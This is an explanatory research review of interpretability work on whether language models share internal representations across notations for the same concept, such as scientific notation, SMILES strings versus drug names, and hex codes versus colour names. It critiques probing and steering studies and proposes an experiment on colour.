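The pair 570 and 5.7 × 10² is closer to a colour name and its code than a picture of 17 + 35 is to the same sum in text. Both numbers are text and represent the same value in different notations, whereas the picture keeps the same digits and mainly changes the medium. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of such numbers to predict the logarithm of their size. In Mistral-7B, one probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median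 error of about 2.3 percent of the number. On numbers in real scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19 percent.

One linear readout can therefore recover size from both notations, at least in simple prompts. But a probe trained on both can succeed even if the notations don't share a direction. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on one notation and tested it on the other, R² dropped to 0.56 one way and 0.34 the other way.

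The drop may occur because the notations use partly different directions, but there are two other possible reasons. One is a constant offset between the notations, which would lower R² but disappear after centring. The other, which Yuchi and colleagues favour, is that many different probes fit equally well when the training data contains only one kind of number, and most of those probes need not work on other kinds.

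The two papers therefore do not conflict. The R² of 0.998 comes from a probe trained on both notations at once, while the 53.2 percent comes from directions found in one format and applied to the other. When directions from one format were tested on the other, both papers found partial transfer, although an R² and a share of a causal effect are not on the same scale. Both are also open to the objection that a method trained only on text does not favour directions that also work in pictures over directions that work just as well in text alone. Notations within text may also share more than text and pictures do, since Wu and colleagues changed a sum in digits with a vector from number words without needing to rotate it.

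Yuchi and colleagues also asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear probe at the end of the question predicted the larger number far more accurately than the models answered:

| Model | Probe | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
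| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven open models | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so mixing the notations caused the errors. The much larger GPT-4.1 got 94.2 percent of mixed pairs right, but Yuchi and colleagues could not probe its internal vectors.

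The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 examples, while the models had one example in the prompt. Llama-2 chose whichever position had been correct in that example and switched when the example was reversed, so it failed partly because it didn't understand the task. Giving the models up to five examples helped all of them, but the small ones stayed near chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7 percent.

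The probe may also have made part of the comparison itself, since a linear probe can subtract and the sign of log a − log b shows which number is larger. If the probe did only this, it should be no better than comparing the sizes that the earlier probes predicted. In four of the seven models it was much better, which suggests that these models had already compared the numbers but did not use the result in their answers.

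One reason could be that probes for scientific notation worked best near the top of the network, where a representation may come too late to affect the answer. Across the seven models, probe accuracy in the first three layers correlated strongly with answer accuracy.

To test whether better internal representations help, the researchers fine-tuned the models and added the probe's error to the usual training loss:

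total loss = loss on the answer text + 0.02 × loss of the comparison probe

This training adjusts the model's vectors so that the probe can separate the two cases more easily. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, and adding the probing loss raised it to 94.8 percent, removing more than a third of the remaining errors. Llama-3.1-8B became slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which suggests that the models mainly had to learn to use information they already had. But Yuchi and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors while a model was answering, so it is unclear whether the answer depends on the direction the probe found.

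### Molecules with three notations

Chemistry has notations very similar to those for colour. Aspirin has a common name, a systematic name (2-acetyloxybenzoic acid) and a SMILES string, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, which lists the atoms and the bonds between them. The systematic name and the SMILES string describe the molecule's parts, just as rgb(255, 140, 0) and #FF8C00 describe the parts of a colour. The common name is like "dark orange" because it doesn't describe the structure.

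Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, compared these notations for 896 approved drugs. They averaged a model's vectors over a short prompt, centred each notation separately, and found the SMILES vector with the smallest angle to each name's vector. In the best layer of each model, a drug's common name was closest to the right SMILES string only 0.7 to 2.8 percent of the time. For systematic names, the figure was 1.8 to 4.0 percent in general models, and 13.5 and 15.0 percent in two models trained on chemistry.

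In a single layer, chance would match about one drug in 896, or 0.11 percent. A score of 0.7 percent means six matches, and choosing the best of up to 49 layers can produce several by luck. The weakest results for common names are therefore barely distinguishable from chance, but the link between the two structural notations in the chemistry models is clear.

These low scores are evidence against a shared representation but not against matched ones, because Saadi and Wang compared the representations without allowing a rotation between them. The missing test is to fit a rotation on some of the drugs and check whether it maps the others to the right SMILES strings.

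Separate representations can leave a model able to answer a question about a molecule when given one notation but not the other. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, one of the chemistry models, correctly gave the condition a drug treats for 38.8 percent of common names but only 2.1 percent of SMILES strings. It did better with SMILES at detecting a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms, scoring 94.6 percent compared with 76.7 percent for names. All seven models in this comparison did better with names on the first task and with SMILES on the second.

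The first gap remains even for drugs that the model could name from their SMILES strings, so failure to recognise the drug does not explain it. ChemDFM wrote the correct name for 62 of the SMILES strings. For those drugs, it gave the right medical use 40.3 percent of the time when given the name and 3.2 percent when given the SMILES string. When a prompt combined the SMILES string of one drug with the name of another, the model usually identified the drug from the name, but its answers about the benzene ring followed the SMILES string. This is hard to reconcile with a single representation of the molecule shared by both notations.

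In a causal test, Saadi and Wang also replaced the vector at the end of a SMILES prompt with the vector from the matching name prompt. This closed 76 to 138 percent of the gap in the score for the correct medical use, while vectors from other drugs made the score worse. But the prompts ended with "is primarily used to treat", so the vector from the name prompt may already have contained the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents the molecule.

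Training can bring a model's representations of two notations closer together. *Multilingual Molecular Representation Learning via Contrastive Pre-training* (2021) trained a model to align SMILES strings with systematic names, and the CKA between their representations was high in the deeper layers. Saadi and Wang trained small add-ons that made a model respond to a SMILES string as if it also had the name. In ChemDFM, the add-ons raised the average number of correct facts per drug from 0.05 to 0.87. However, each drug needed its own add-on, and a single map that worked for new drugs would have been much better evidence that the two arrangements match.

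### How simple must the map be?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and the fitted maps also worked on new test data. Testing on held-out items is therefore necessary, but it doesn't make up for an overly flexible map.

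*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) restricts its maps to linear ones, partly to preserve the meaning of the original representations. A rotation is stricter still. The number of values that a researcher can adjust shows how much freedom each map has:

| Map | In 3 dimensions | In 22 dimensions | In 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | 3 | 231 | 8.4 million |
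| Rotation and one scale | 4 | 232 | 8.4 million |
| Any linear map | 9 | 484 | 16.8 million |

Even a rotation has far more adjustable values than the roughly 570,000 coordinates that represent 140 colour names in 4,096 dimensions. Random vectors in so many dimensions are also all about equally far apart, so some rotation maps almost any set of 140 onto any other. Real internal vectors are less spread out, but a rotation can still overfit them.

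The remedy is to reduce the representations of each notation to a few dimensions before fitting the map. In the number experiments, 100 answers in 22 dimensions give 2,200 coordinates, and the scaled rotation has 232 adjustable values. Colours need only three dimensions, so a rotation would have three adjustable values. The researcher should choose the dimensions separately for names and codes, because using the match to choose them is itself a form of fitting.

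A more constrained map can also work better. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* found that rotations transferred probes between different models more successfully than ridge regression, which fits a less constrained linear map.

A test on held-out items is also stricter when those items are less like the ones used for the fit. The 91.4 percent in *Beyond the Readout* comes from new sums, but the fit could use other sums with the same answers. The test of the hidden directions was stricter, because it left out 20 numbers altogether. Leaving out single colour codes would be too weak a test, since #FF8C00 and #FD8E03 are nearly the same orange. A better test would fit the map on reds, greens and blues and then apply it to oranges and purples.

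Maps should also work in both directions. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) warns that a one-way map can succeed by using parts of a vector that don't affect the source network's own behaviour. In Gemma, the scaled rotation from text to pictures recovered 79 percent of the effect for addition and 98 percent for subtraction. From pictures to text, it recovered 95 and 93 percent.

Chaining maps without refitting them is a stronger test. If one rotation maps text onto pictures and another maps addition onto subtraction, their product predicts the map from addition in text to subtraction in pictures. In *Beyond the Readout*, such chains recovered 79.9 percent of the effect in either order, compared with 80.7 percent for maps fitted directly. Two maps that fit their training items perfectly will always chain perfectly on those items, so the test is informative only on new ones. For colours, a map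 from names to hex codes followed by a map from hex codes to rgb() should agree with the direct map from names to rgb() on colours not used to fit any of the three maps.

A relation learned in one condition should also hold in the others. The researchers used only addition in text to fit a rotation that turns the vector for a number into the vector for the next one. After they aligned the four conditions, this rotation led to the right next number in 65 to 70 percent of cases in every condition. But it rarely made the model write that number, so it describes how the number vectors are arranged better than how the model adds. An equivalent test for colour would be to learn the relation "slightly greener" from colour names and apply it to hex codes.

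Even if a rotation mapped colour names perfectly onto hex codes, the model could still represent the codes channel by channel. With suitably scaled weights, R + G + B and the two weighted sums that produce the hue wheel are a rotation of the red, green and blue values. If the model arranged colour names by these three sums, a rotation would map them exactly onto codes stored as three separate channels.

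Ratios of distances can help to show whether the vectors for hex codes reflect how colours look to people or only their channel values, because rotation and uniform scaling leave those ratios unchanged. In RGB values, yellow (#FFFF00) is equally far from red (#FF0000) and green (#00FF00). In CIELAB, it is about 114 units from red but only 66 from green. If yellow is much closer to green than to red in the vectors for both names and codes, then the code vectors reflect how colours look to people, which separate channel values alone would not produce.

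## What experiments on colour have found

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a probe on colour names and tests it on hex codes, or one that swaps internal vectors between the two. Researchers have studied names and codes separately, and their results show which mistakes a direct comparison would have to avoid.

### Colour words and rotated colours

Language models learn something about how colours relate to each other from text alone. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared the vectors for single-word colour terms with the colours' positions in CIELAB, and found significant agreement using both RSA and a fitted linear map. Such a map easily overfits when there are few colours, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) compares only the distances between its 20 colours. *The Origins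 of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, examines one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The vectors for colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, brought two notations together. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples of RGB values with their colour names, followed by a new RGB value to name. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and shades of red, while the test used other shades, such as navy blue. To rule out memorised pairs, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole RGB space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each name then had the wrong code, but the distances between colours stayed the same. In a third version, they assigned names to codes at random. The largest model, GPT-3 with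 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Version | First answer correct | One of three answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated codes | 21% | 36% |
| Random codes | 11% | 13% |

*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes this as evidence that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space and could work out where new colours belong. But GPT-3 may have achieved part of the result more simply, by finding the example with the most similar numbers and copying its name. This could often succeed because the scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red", and it would work with rotated codes but not with random ones. However, Patel and Pavlick report the same pattern, with lower scores, when they counted only exact answers. Copying can't easily explain that, because the exact names were not among the examples.

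The comparison between true and rotated codes is the most informative one for the question of notation. The true codes had almost no advantage, although they should have had one if GPT-3 had linked RGB values to colour names through a shared representation. GPT-3 seems to have relied on the examples in the prompt and fitted the arrangement of the names to whatever arrangement of numbers they contained. This resembles the matched view. But Patel and Pavlick observed only GPT-3's answers, and the model dates from 2020. Current models convert colour codes far more reliably, so the true codes might well have an advantage today.

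### Colour names in ten languages

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examines colour names layer by layer in five text-only models and one vision-language model, with 2 to 9 billion parameters each. Its main dataset contains 8,521 descriptions, such as "dark green", that people wrote for particular colours in ten languages. For each description, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over all tokens. They used a version of CKA to compare the distances between these averages with the CIELAB distances between the colours.

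The agreement was weak. For English descriptions, it peaked at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, then fell by 56 to 88 percent before the last layer, depending on the model. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages use colour words more than how colours look.

The reported peak is in the early to middle layers, but it came even earlier in a control that compared datasets of equal size. The control used five random samples of 122 English descriptions. In three of the five text-only models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), agreement with CIELAB then peaked at layer 0, which contains only the stored token vectors. The model has computed nothing at that point, and the averaged vector for "dark green" is the midpoint between "dark" and "green". In these three models, the match is therefore already present in the token vectors, and later layers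 weaken it.

Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB far better than descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". The match peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 with a basic term and at 0.07 to 0.10 without one, which Loyola and colleagues describe as a three- to fourfold difference. They suggest that the models represent colours more as humans do when a description includes a standard colour category.

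Shared words could produce the same difference. "Dark green" and "light green" have a word in common, so their averaged vectors are close, and the colours are similar too. "Dull teal" and "shark skin", another description in the dataset, share no words. A fairer comparison would measure distances only between descriptions with no word in common, such as "bright red" and "dark orange".

Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate warm from cool colours, and the best reached 96.7 percent accuracy in layer 6 of Mistral. The vectors can therefore contain colour information even when the CKA score is low. A probe can use a single direction in the vectors, whereas differences unrelated to colour, such as how common or figurative a description is, also affect CKA.

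One paper argues that layers with better CIELAB agreement, measured by CKA, also do better on colour tasks. It cites a correlation of 0.70 for one task in Llama, but only 15 of the 120 correlations calculated were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 percent threshold. The link between CKA and task accuracy is therefore much less certain than the 0.70 suggests.

The comparison between languages bears more directly on notation. For colours with descriptions in two languages, Loyola and colleagues measured how well the distances in one language matched those in the other:

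| Model | Input | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B (also reads images) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In all six models, agreement was lower in the middle layers than at the input. If the middle layers were a hub shared across languages, agreement should be highest there. The lower agreement also seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that the advantage of translations over unrelated sentences was largest in the middle layers.

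The two results may still be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues tested whether a sentence lies closer to its translation than to other sentences, while Loyola and colleagues tested whether all the distances between colours agree. The colour descriptions are also not translations of each other. If an English speaker calls a colour "shark skin" and a Spanish speaker calls it grey, the two vectors may move apart as the model processes the meaning of "shark", even if the model has a single concept of grey. The descriptions may also provide too little context, since they are only a few words long and Anthropic found that languages share more features towards the end of a paragraph.

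The high agreement at the input may be partly an artefact. CKA gives higher scores to unrelated data when there are few items and many dimensions, and the Portuguese part of the dataset has only 159 distinct colours. Loyola and colleagues found that agreement between languages and agreement with CIELAB were both highest in layers where the vectors spread over many dimensions, with correlations of 0.76 or more. They conclude that this spread preserves the arrangement of colours, but the bias in CKA would produce the same correlation for the comparison between languages. Shuffled data scored near zero in their comparison with CIELAB, but they report no such check for pairs of languages. Until someone runs that check in every layer, the decline in agreement is weak evidence against a hub.

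### Hex codes and the colour wheel

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, studied hex codes in the way Loyola and colleagues studied colour names. They prompted the model with "The description of the color given as", followed by a hex code such as #9B081A. In each layer, they recorded the vector at the last token and measured the angles between the vectors for different colours. They drew a two-dimensional map in which the distances between colours matched these angles as closely as possible.

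Singh and Chopra used people's judgments of how similar colours look, from a collection that Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues assembled for *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They compared the distances with representational similarity analysis (RSA) and the maps with a Procrustes fit.

In the best layer of Llama 3 8B, the hex codes formed a clear colour wheel. Agreement with people's judgments rose through the early layers, peaked at an early to middle depth and then fell. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern. In Qwen3 4B, agreement partly recovered in the later layers before it fell again.

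Singh and Chopra did not compare the wheel with one computed from the codes' channel values, which are enough to produce a wheel on their own. The rise in agreement through the early layers does not show that the model combines the channels into a colour either. Under Llama 3's tokenizer rule, the last token of #9B081A is A, the second digit of the blue channel, so the input vector at that token contains nothing about red or green. Agreement has to improve once attention brings in the other digits, even if the model only collects the three channel values without combining them.

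Singh and Chopra also list phrases that the models wrote after such prompts, which give a hint of what the models can calculate. For #9B081A, the phrases include "dark red" and "maroon", along with channel values of 60, 3 and 10 percent, all correct to within one point. But they also include a lightness of 12.7 percent. Most design software defines lightness as the average of the largest and smallest channels, which gives 32 percent. For the light blue #73B7C3, the phrases include a lightness of 84.3 percent, but the same formula gives 61 percent.

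Accurate channels and a poor combined value are what one would expect if the models store the channels separately. But the models needed all three channels to arrive at "maroon". The evidence is also a few selected phrases from three models, so it is only a reason to run a proper test.

### Why the two depth profiles can't be compared

It is tempting to put the two studies together. Names match human colour space best at or near the input, and codes match it a few layers later, so perhaps a code joins the representation of its name in the early to middle layers. But the studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

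| | Colour names | Hex codes |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Loyola and colleagues | Singh and Chopra |
| Colours | Thousands that people described freely | A set from experiments on similarity |
| Vector | Average over all tokens | Last token only |
| Reference | CIELAB distances | People's similarity judgments |
| Measure | CKA | RSA and Procrustes fit |

The choice of vector alone can change the peak's layer and height. Loyola and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the last token's vector instead of the average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the peak for names moved from layer 0 to layer 3. The peak rose from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B and fell from 0.20 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 2B. A later peak for codes could therefore be due only to using the last token.

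Averaging over a hex code's tokens would not allow a fair comparison with a colour name. If a tokenizer splits codes into single characters, #FF8C00 (orange) and #008CFF (blue) contain the same tokens in a different order, so their averages at the input would be nearly or exactly the same, whereas the words "orange" and "blue" have different input representations. A fair comparison needs an equivalent position in both notations, such as a word that follows the name or the code in an otherwise identical sentence.

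### Changing the hue inside a model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) changed the hue represented inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" through the model and recorded the vector at the last token in layer 19 of 32. The vectors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along another dimension.

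They sorted the colours by hue into 5 to 10 groups and averaged the vectors in each group. They then moved in small steps from one average to the next, for example from the reds to the oranges. At every step they changed the vector of a single prompt:

new vector = old vector + (point on the path − average over all colours)

They ran the remaining layers and recorded the probabilities of seven words, from "red" to "purple". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path. The model therefore uses the directions along which the codes differ in hue, at least when it is about to name the colour.

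This result is hard to interpret, however, because the last token of the prompt, "color", comes after the code and directly before the answer. By layer 19, the vector at that token may already encode the next word, "orange". If so, Bhalla and colleagues changed the answer rather than the representation of the code.

The experiment also can't rule out that layer 19 stores only the three channel values and later layers compute the name from them. Red codes and blue codes have different average channel values, so a shift from one group to the other changes the channels as well as the hue, and such a model would respond in the same way. Every prompt contained a hex code, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shift computed from colour names would also have worked.

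*Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL*, a notebook from UKP Lab in Darmstadt, shows that such an intervention can easily seem to succeed. It tests for a hue circle in a vision-language model given pictures instead of codes. On pictures outside the training set, a circle fitted the vectors better than a half circle, scoring 0.92 against 0.80 for plain colours and 0.94 against 0.80 for textured ones.

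The notebook then moves a vector 85 percent of the way from blue to red and reports that the decoded hue changes from 240 to 349 degrees. The decoder is a linear map that can fit all the pictures perfectly because it has 2,048 numbers per picture and at most 360 pictures to fit. The moved vector must therefore decode as 85 percent red and 15 percent blue, which has a hue of 349 degrees. Random vectors would almost certainly give the same result. The notebook calls this a causal intervention, but it never puts the changed vector back into the model, so the result gives no evidence about what the model uses.

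### Features with colour labels

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for a link between names and codes, because a single feature might respond to both. Neuronpedia lists several candidates:

| Model and layer | Automatic label |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | "colors and color-related words" |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1 | "color codes and their related representations in various formats" |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 6 | "hexadecimal color codes and color-related values" |
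| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | "hexadecimal numbers and colors" |

Language models wrote the Neuronpedia labels for these features after looking at examples, and the labels can be wrong or too broad. The label for layer 1 of Llama suggests a feature for colour in any notation, and the label for layer 6 could cover names as well as codes. The Gemma feature has a second label, written by a different model, that covers sequences of hexadecimal digits in general, including numbers in program code that begin with 0x. If the second label is right, the feature responds to hexadecimal text and has no special connection to colour.

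Neuronpedia also shows that the GPT-2 feature activates most strongly on the words "red" and "green" in ordinary sentences, and that it makes "hue", "pigment" and "RGB" more likely to come next. This connects colour words with the vocabulary of colour codes. But "red" and "green" activate the feature about equally, at 19.8 and 18.5, so it indicates that a word is a colour but not which one. A shared representation would need features that respond to both "dark orange" and #FF8C00 but not to "navy" or #000080. Running these four inputs through the model and comparing the lists of active features would test this.

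Counting the sparse autoencoder features that a colour name and its hex code share could miss a shared representation. In the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained, no small group of features covered all the colours. Many overlapping features each responded to part of the range of hues. If the vectors for a name and its code differ slightly, they may activate neighbouring features instead of the same ones, and the count would understate their similarity. Comparing whole groups of features is safer. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features differed between autoencoders, but the arrangement that the features formed together was largely the same.

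### What answers can add

Xia and colleagues found that GPT-4o's performance at completing colour designs differed greatly depending on whether colours were written as words, hex codes or RGB values. They also tried a combined notation, a colour word followed by its code in brackets, reasoning that the word would supply meaning and the code precision. If the combination improved performance, that would not be evidence against a shared representation, because the code specifies one shade within the range that the name covers.

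The source of a difference is easier to find if the prompt explains the notation. In the guessing game in *ColorRef* (2026), a model turns a colour description into CIELAB coordinates and revises its guess after feedback. One version of the prompt adds a legend explaining, for instance, that a higher second coordinate means more red. If the legend improves the guesses, the model could represent the colour but not express it correctly in CIELAB coordinates. The same comparison would be useful for hex codes, using prompts with and without a reminder that the pairs of digits stand for red, green and blue.

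Similarity ratings give more detail than single answers. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) describes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the differences between 93 colours from 0 to 7, given only their hex codes. The researchers collected ratings for all 4,278 pairs five times, compared their structure with that of human ratings, and found correspondences between the two. However, a model could produce reasonable ratings by comparing the red, green and blue channels one at a time, so the human ratings should also be compared with plain RGB distances.

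Collecting the same ratings for colour names would make this a test of notation. The errors would be most useful, because correct ratings should agree across notations however the model represents the colours. If a model overestimated the difference between the same two greens in both notations, and did so for many pairs, the errors would most likely have a common source.

### An experiment that compares names and codes directly

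Yuchi and colleagues have run the basic version of this experiment on numbers in ordinary and scientific notation. Most of the material for a colour version already exists. The dataset that Loyola and colleagues used pairs more than 4,600 English descriptions with exact colours, which a researcher can write as hex codes. Changing each channel of a code by a few units makes it unlikely that the model has seen that code next to the description.

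The prompts should differ only in the notation, for example "The paint is dark orange and" and "The paint is #FF8C00 and". They should not mention colour or ask for a colour name, so that the vectors don't already contain an answer. The researcher would record the vector at the last token of the name or code and again at "and", which is the same token in both prompts. The researcher should choose the layer using colours that don't appear in the final test.

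To keep the probe from relying on near-duplicates, the researcher can divide the colour wheel into twelve 30-degree sectors, train the probe on names from eleven, and test whether it can find the hue of codes in the twelfth. All descriptions that share a colour word should be in the same set, training or test, since shared words may have inflated the scores for basic colour terms.

People disagree about colour names, so perfect transfer between names and hex codes is not a realistic goal. Marjieh and colleagues compared their online naming experiment with an earlier laboratory one. When participants chose names from a fixed list, the agreement between the two experiments was 0.73 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. A fair upper limit for transfer between names and codes is the performance of a probe trained on some people's descriptions and tested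 on other people's descriptions of the same colours. Transfer between hex codes and rgb() values has no such limit, because the conversion is exact.

Hue alone can't settle the matter, because a linear probe can calculate it fairly well from separate channels. A better property is colourfulness, or how far a colour is from grey. The researcher could train a probe on names to separate greys such as "charcoal" and "silver" from colours such as "maroon" and "teal", apply it to the two greys and two coloured codes from the earlier example, and compute

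D = score(#202020) + score(#909090) − score(#902020) − score(#209090)

If the vectors contained only separate channels, D would be exactly 0. Other pairs of values, such as 30 and 70, give more sets of four. If D has the same sign in nearly all the sets, and the probe gives that sign to the names of greys, then the model has combined the channels and represents the result along a direction it also uses for names.

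The probe needs to be trained on colour names and then tested on hex codes. A grey code repeats the same pair of digits three times, and a model could represent this repetition without representing colour, so a probe trained on codes might learn to detect only the repetition. Training on names such as "charcoal" and "silver" avoids this problem because the words contain no such pattern. The test works best in a model that tokenises each digit separately, such as Qwen2.5.

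Probes should be tested in both directions, from names to codes and from codes to names, because transfer may not be symmetrical, as Yuchi and colleagues found for numbers. A probe trained on codes can rely on channel values that the vectors for names may not contain, so it could fail on names even if a probe trained on names works on codes. If both directions fail after centring, a rotation in a few dimensions can be fitted on some sectors of the colour wheel and tested on the others. If it works on those sectors, that would favour matched representations.

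The last part is a causal test, which needs only a small change to the experiment by Bhalla and colleagues. The researcher would average the vectors for red names and for blue names, rather than for red and blue codes, and add the difference between the averages to the vector of a blue code. The researcher could then measure the result with the recovery ratio from *Beyond the Readout*, treating the shift from names as the borrowed change and the shift from codes as the model's own.

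The researcher should make the change at the last token of the code and ask the question afterwards, so that the vector can't already contain the answer. Both kinds of shift may have a small effect, because the model can still use the unchanged digits when it processes later tokens. If even the shift from codes has no effect, the ratio is meaningless.

Suppose that a researcher uses colour names to shift a model's representation of #008CFF from blue towards red, then asks in separate prompts whether the colour is warm and what its RGB values are. If the model classifies the colour as warm but still converts the code to rgb(0, 140, 255), it has a representation of the colour that names can change, and it keeps the digits separately. If it also gives a high red value, the RGB channels and the colour probably depend on the same directions.

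## What the findings say about the structure of latent spaces

A model's latent space is the space of all the vectors that its residual stream can hold. The three answers arrange colours differently in that space. Let c be a colour's coordinates, such as the cosine and sine of its hue, and let V be a table of the directions along which the model represents them. Then

- shared: h = V c + other content, for both names and codes
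- matched: h = V c + other content for names, but h = Q V c + other content for codes
- channel-by-channel: h = red × v₁ + green × v₂ + blue × v₃ + other content, for codes

The formulas treat an internal vector h as a sum of separate parts, an idea from the linear representation hypothesis. Q is a rotation, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are directions. The other content includes the notation and the surrounding text.

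### Directions, circles and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a single line. The second is that an internal vector is the sum of a few such features out of a very large number. They dispute only the first.

A single line in latent space can represent a property such as warmth. A colour name and its hex code would share a representation of warmth if both moved the latent vector in the same "warm" direction. Hue needs at least two dimensions because it is circular.

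Two dimensions could still hold two unrelated features, so Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. The coordinates of a circle do not split because each one limits the other, so a hue with a cosine of 1 must have a sine of 0.

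By this definition, the researcher's choice of codes partly determines whether colour codes form one feature or three. If the codes are drawn at random from all 16.8 million, the red value provides no information about green or blue, so a model that stores the channels separately has three one-dimensional features. But if the sample contains only fully saturated colours, the channels depend on each other, and the hexagon they form can look like a single circular feature. A test should therefore vary the three channels independently.

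Engels and colleagues looked for circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and examining the part of the internal vectors that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles in calendar order. Intervention experiments suggested that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days or months.

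However, finding a circle does not show how the model calculates. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, got 14, and converted that to February, rather than going round a circle of twelve. Similarly, a model could represent hex codes on a colour wheel and still answer questions about them by calculating with the digits.

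Some features follow more complicated curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation. Changing the vector within these six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe also recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that a feature lies along a single direction. The curve is a compromise, since 150 separate directions would waste space and a single line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

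The model also represents the width of the line as a second curve, which it has to compare with the first. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by transforming their vectors and taking the dot product. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, which gives a high score when the line is nearly full. A model can therefore apply a rotation between two of its representations, as the matched view requires for connecting a colour name with its hex code. But these heads only compare two numbers. To use a fact about "dark orange" when processing #FF8C00, the model would also have to map its representation of the colour from one set of directions to the other.

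The shape of a feature also affects steering. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compares two ways of changing the weekday represented in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the vector around the circle from Monday to Friday made Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the most likely answers in turn. When the vector moved in a straight line across the circle instead, the model began to predict words that were not days.

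Unlike a circle of weekdays, the colour wheel has colours in its middle. Averaging the channels of dark orange (#FF8C00) and blue (#008CFF) gives #808C80, a greyish green. If a model stored each channel along a straight line, the vector halfway between those for the two codes would represent this greyish green. If it stored only hue, on a circle, the halfway point would represent no hue. Steering the model along the straight line between the two vectors and checking which colour it outputs could therefore help to distinguish these arrangements.

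A model could therefore represent a concept written in two notations along one direction (like warmth), on one curve (like hue), or on two curves, one for each notation, that a rotation aligns.

The arrangement can also change with the task. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences that contained dates. When the question was who had done something first, a circle fitted the vectors best. When the question was about a season, separate clusters fitted best. The question came after the dates, so it can only have changed the vectors at later tokens. Colour names and hex codes could also have matching arrangements under one question but not another, which is another reason to compare them before any question appears.

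### How word statistics could produce the same shape twice

Two notations could end up with matching shapes even if the model never learned that they mean the same thing. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these shapes by how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, they use a score that is approximately

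score = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

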